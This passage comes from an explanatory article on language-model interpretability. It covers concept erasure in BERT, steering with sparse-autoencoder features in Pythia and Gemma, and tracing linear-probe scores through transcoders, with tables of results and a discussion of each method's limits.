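|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| 4 | (4, 4) | (4.5, 4.5) |

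A second probe can still classify four of the six correctly. Erasing its direction, (1, 1), sets every activation to zero, which removes the information about happiness as well as the information about cats. If the network's output then changes, the reason may be that the network was using the information about happiness. Erasing the difference of means, (1, 0), would have been better, because it would make texts with and without a cat identical and leave happiness readable from neuron 2.

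Elazar and colleagues applied their method to BERT, a language model from Google that predicts words from their context. In their first experiment, the input included the word to be predicted, and BERT's accuracy was 94%. They erased six grammatical and other properties from the last layer, which has 768 neurons:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions erased | Word accuracy afterwards | After erasing as many random directions |
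|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

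The last column is a control for general damage. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it by about 4, so most of the loss came from the particular directions erased.

The control is less reassuring for grammatical relations. Erasing them meant removing 738 directions, and removing that many destroys nearly all the information in the layer, whichever directions they are. BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words was 4.7% both after this erasure and after erasing random directions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for Elazar and colleagues' claim that grammatical relations matter for word prediction.

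In a second control, they gave the correct label back as an extra input and retrained only the output step. Accuracy recovered to 74% for grammatical relations and to at least 92% for everything else. This makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the extra input and training also improved an intact BERT by 3 to 4 points.

The kind of mistake BERT makes is more convincing evidence that it uses part-of-speech information than the size of the drop in accuracy. After Elazar and colleagues erased information about the 12 parts of speech, BERT's accuracy on hidden conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final". Of 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, it filled 200 with nouns or verbs before the erasure and 3,982 afterwards. Random damage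 would be unlikely to produce this confusion.

### When erasing a concept changes nothing

Phrase boundaries were easy to read from BERT's last layer, but erasing this information slightly improved the model's predictions. Across the six properties, the ranking by probe accuracy had almost no relation to the ranking by how much erasing each property harmed predictions, though six properties are too few to establish much.

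It is tempting to conclude that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries, but three things complicate this:

- *The task.* When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing the ends of phrases lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random directions. This is a small effect, but in the opposite direction.
- *The layer.* For hidden words, erasing the ends of phrases did the most damage at layer 6 of 12. BERT may have finished using the information before the last layer.
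- *The form of the information.* The method erases only what a linear probe can find. In the invented table of photographs, the average activations with and without a person are both (1, 1), so there is no linear trace to erase, yet the next layer could still work out whether a photograph shows a person.

Something like the last case seems to happen in BERT. Elazar and colleagues used inputs that included the word itself and erased information about the 12 parts of speech at each of the first seven layers in turn. Probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, so those layers had recovered most of the information.

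Ravichander and colleagues suggest that if a network still does its task after a property is completely erased, it doesn't need that property. Barez and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the property was unused before the erasure. Both can be right, because a network may normally use a property but have another way to produce the same output without it.

### Steering towards a concept

Steering pushes the activations along a direction instead of removing that direction from them. If pushing them towards "cat" makes a language model write about cats, the later layers respond to that direction. But this doesn't show that they respond to it in ordinary use, because a strong push can create activations that no real text produces. If nothing happens, the push may have been too weak or in the wrong direction. TCAV measures the effect of a tiny push, so it avoids unrealistic activations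 but can't predict the effect of a large push.

A direction that is perfect for detecting a concept can also be bad for steering. In the cat example, the network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), and the classifier reads cats along (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to a text's activations is the same as adding two units of "cat" and removing one unit of "happy":

(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 1)

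The classifier's output doesn't depend on happiness, but steering with its weights makes the text less happy. Steering along (1, 0) would change only "cat".

Activation patching, which Barez and colleagues also describe, changes the activations by a more realistic amount. The analyst runs the network on one text with a cat and one without, then copies only the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction from the first run into the second. If the output shifts towards cats, the copied part is enough to influence it. The analyst still has to choose the layer and the token, and a wrong choice can make a concept look unused.

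### Features that detect one concept but change several

*From Isolation to Entanglement* tests whether features that detect only one concept also change only one. Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. The grammar let the researchers control how often two concepts, such as "positive" and "science", occurred together.

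They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained probes and several kinds of SAE on the activations. For each concept, they measured how closely a probe's output, or the best SAE feature, correlated with the labels. The probes' scores stayed stable until the correlation between the two concepts in the training data reached 0.5, then declined, with a sharp drop at about 0.9. If each concept applies to half the sentences, their labels agree on 75% of sentences at a correlation of 0.5 and on 95% at 0.9. Probes therefore still work despite a fairly strong correlate in this setting, where exceptions are plentiful and the labels are perfect.

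Two further scores describe how features and concepts match up. Both start from a table of how important each feature is for predicting each concept:

- *Disentanglement* is 1 if a feature helps to predict only one concept, and 0 if it is equally important for all of them.
- *Completeness* is 1 if a single feature does all the work of predicting a concept, and 0 if all features contribute equally.

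Each score is 1 minus an entropy that is scaled to have a maximum of 1. With four concepts, a feature whose importance is split 90% to 10% between two of them has a disentanglement of 0.77. With 100 features, a concept that depends equally on ten of them has a completeness of 0.5.

The sparse autoencoders had high disentanglement, meaning that most features were tied to one concept, but fairly low completeness, because each concept was spread over many features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might not change its concept enough, but would not affect other concepts.

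To test this, they took the feature that correlated best with each concept and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A probe on the model's final layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. (A rise in probability from 50% to 90% is a change of 2.2.) The table gives the average steering selectivity (the target's change divided by the summed changes in the other concepts, ignoring signs), with the best feature in brackets:

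| Type of SAE | Correlation in its training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the basic design) | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K (keeps only the largest entries) | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Shift SAE (trained on differences between sentences) | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
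| Shift SAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering usually raised the target concept, but a steering selectivity of 0.25 means that the changes in other concepts add up to four times the change in the target. That sum covers many values, such as "passive", "negative" and "fantasy". If it includes all seven to nine values outside the target's own category, a feature that changed every value equally would score only 0.11 to 0.14. So the features favour their own concepts, but much less than their disentanglement suggests.

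The reverse measure, independence, is the effect of steering a concept's own feature on that concept, divided by the summed effects of steering the other concepts' features on it. Its averages ranged from 0.23 to 0.76, so steering a feature meant for one concept also changed others.

Interactions between features don't explain these side effects. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Suppose one feature raises "past" by 3 and "passive" by 1, while another raises "past" by 0.5 and "passive" by 2. Steering both raises "past" by 3.5 and "passive" by 3. The effects add even though each feature affects both concepts.

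Another possible explanation is that the features that best detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output, as Arad and colleagues found earlier. Mueller and colleagues therefore also chose features by their estimated influence on the final-layer probe. These features had larger effects, but steering with them was generally slightly less selective.

The experiment is good evidence against using correlations to infer how selectively a feature steers a model, especially as it used simple sentences with perfect labels. It is less informative about what the models would write, because the main measurements come from another probe, which may itself respond to something the model doesn't use. Setting a feature to five times its normal maximum may also have side effects that a smaller value would not. The few published text samples do show visible changes. For example,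 after steering towards "science", Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a girl who had a rare genetic disorder.

### Tracing where a probe's score comes from

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace a probe's score back through a language model. They replace part of each layer with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that resembles an SAE but imitates the layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. They can then calculate how much each of the transcoder's features contributes to the probe's score. Researchers normally use this method to trace the score of the next word.

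For each prompt, they traced both scores and then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces, or in both. These are the results for two of the four concepts they studied in Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
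| Only in the next word's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, a large part of the probe's score came from features that the model didn't need to produce its next word. But features shared by the probe's score and the next word contributed even more to the score, and removing them often changed the next word. For truthfulness, even the features found only in the probe's trace affected the next word in a quarter of cases. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features left the truthfulness score unchanged. Palit and colleagues' conclusion that representing a concept and producing output rely on separate mechanisms is therefore too strong.

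Some of the separation also comes from the method itself, because it selects features that appear in one trace and not the other. And the effect on the next word is a narrow test of whether the model uses the information. Recognising an insult in a quotation might not affect the model's next word but could still affect how it responds a few sentences later.

Tracing can show what produced the probe's score, which an intervention on the probe's direction can't. Erasing a "sentiment" direction might change the output, but it wouldn't show whether the direction represents sentiment. In Palit and colleagues' traces, the most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was almost equally active on positive and negative ones. It seemed to detect the kind of text rather than whether the opinion was favourable. One of the main features for truthfulness was active on the names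 of cities and countries, probably because many false statements in the dataset were geographical, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". An analyst who finds such a feature can test the probe on false statements that contain no place names.

However, a trace can include only features that the transcoder has learned. If the transcoder merges two concepts into one feature or misses a concept, the trace will too, so a plausible trace still needs an ablation to confirm it.
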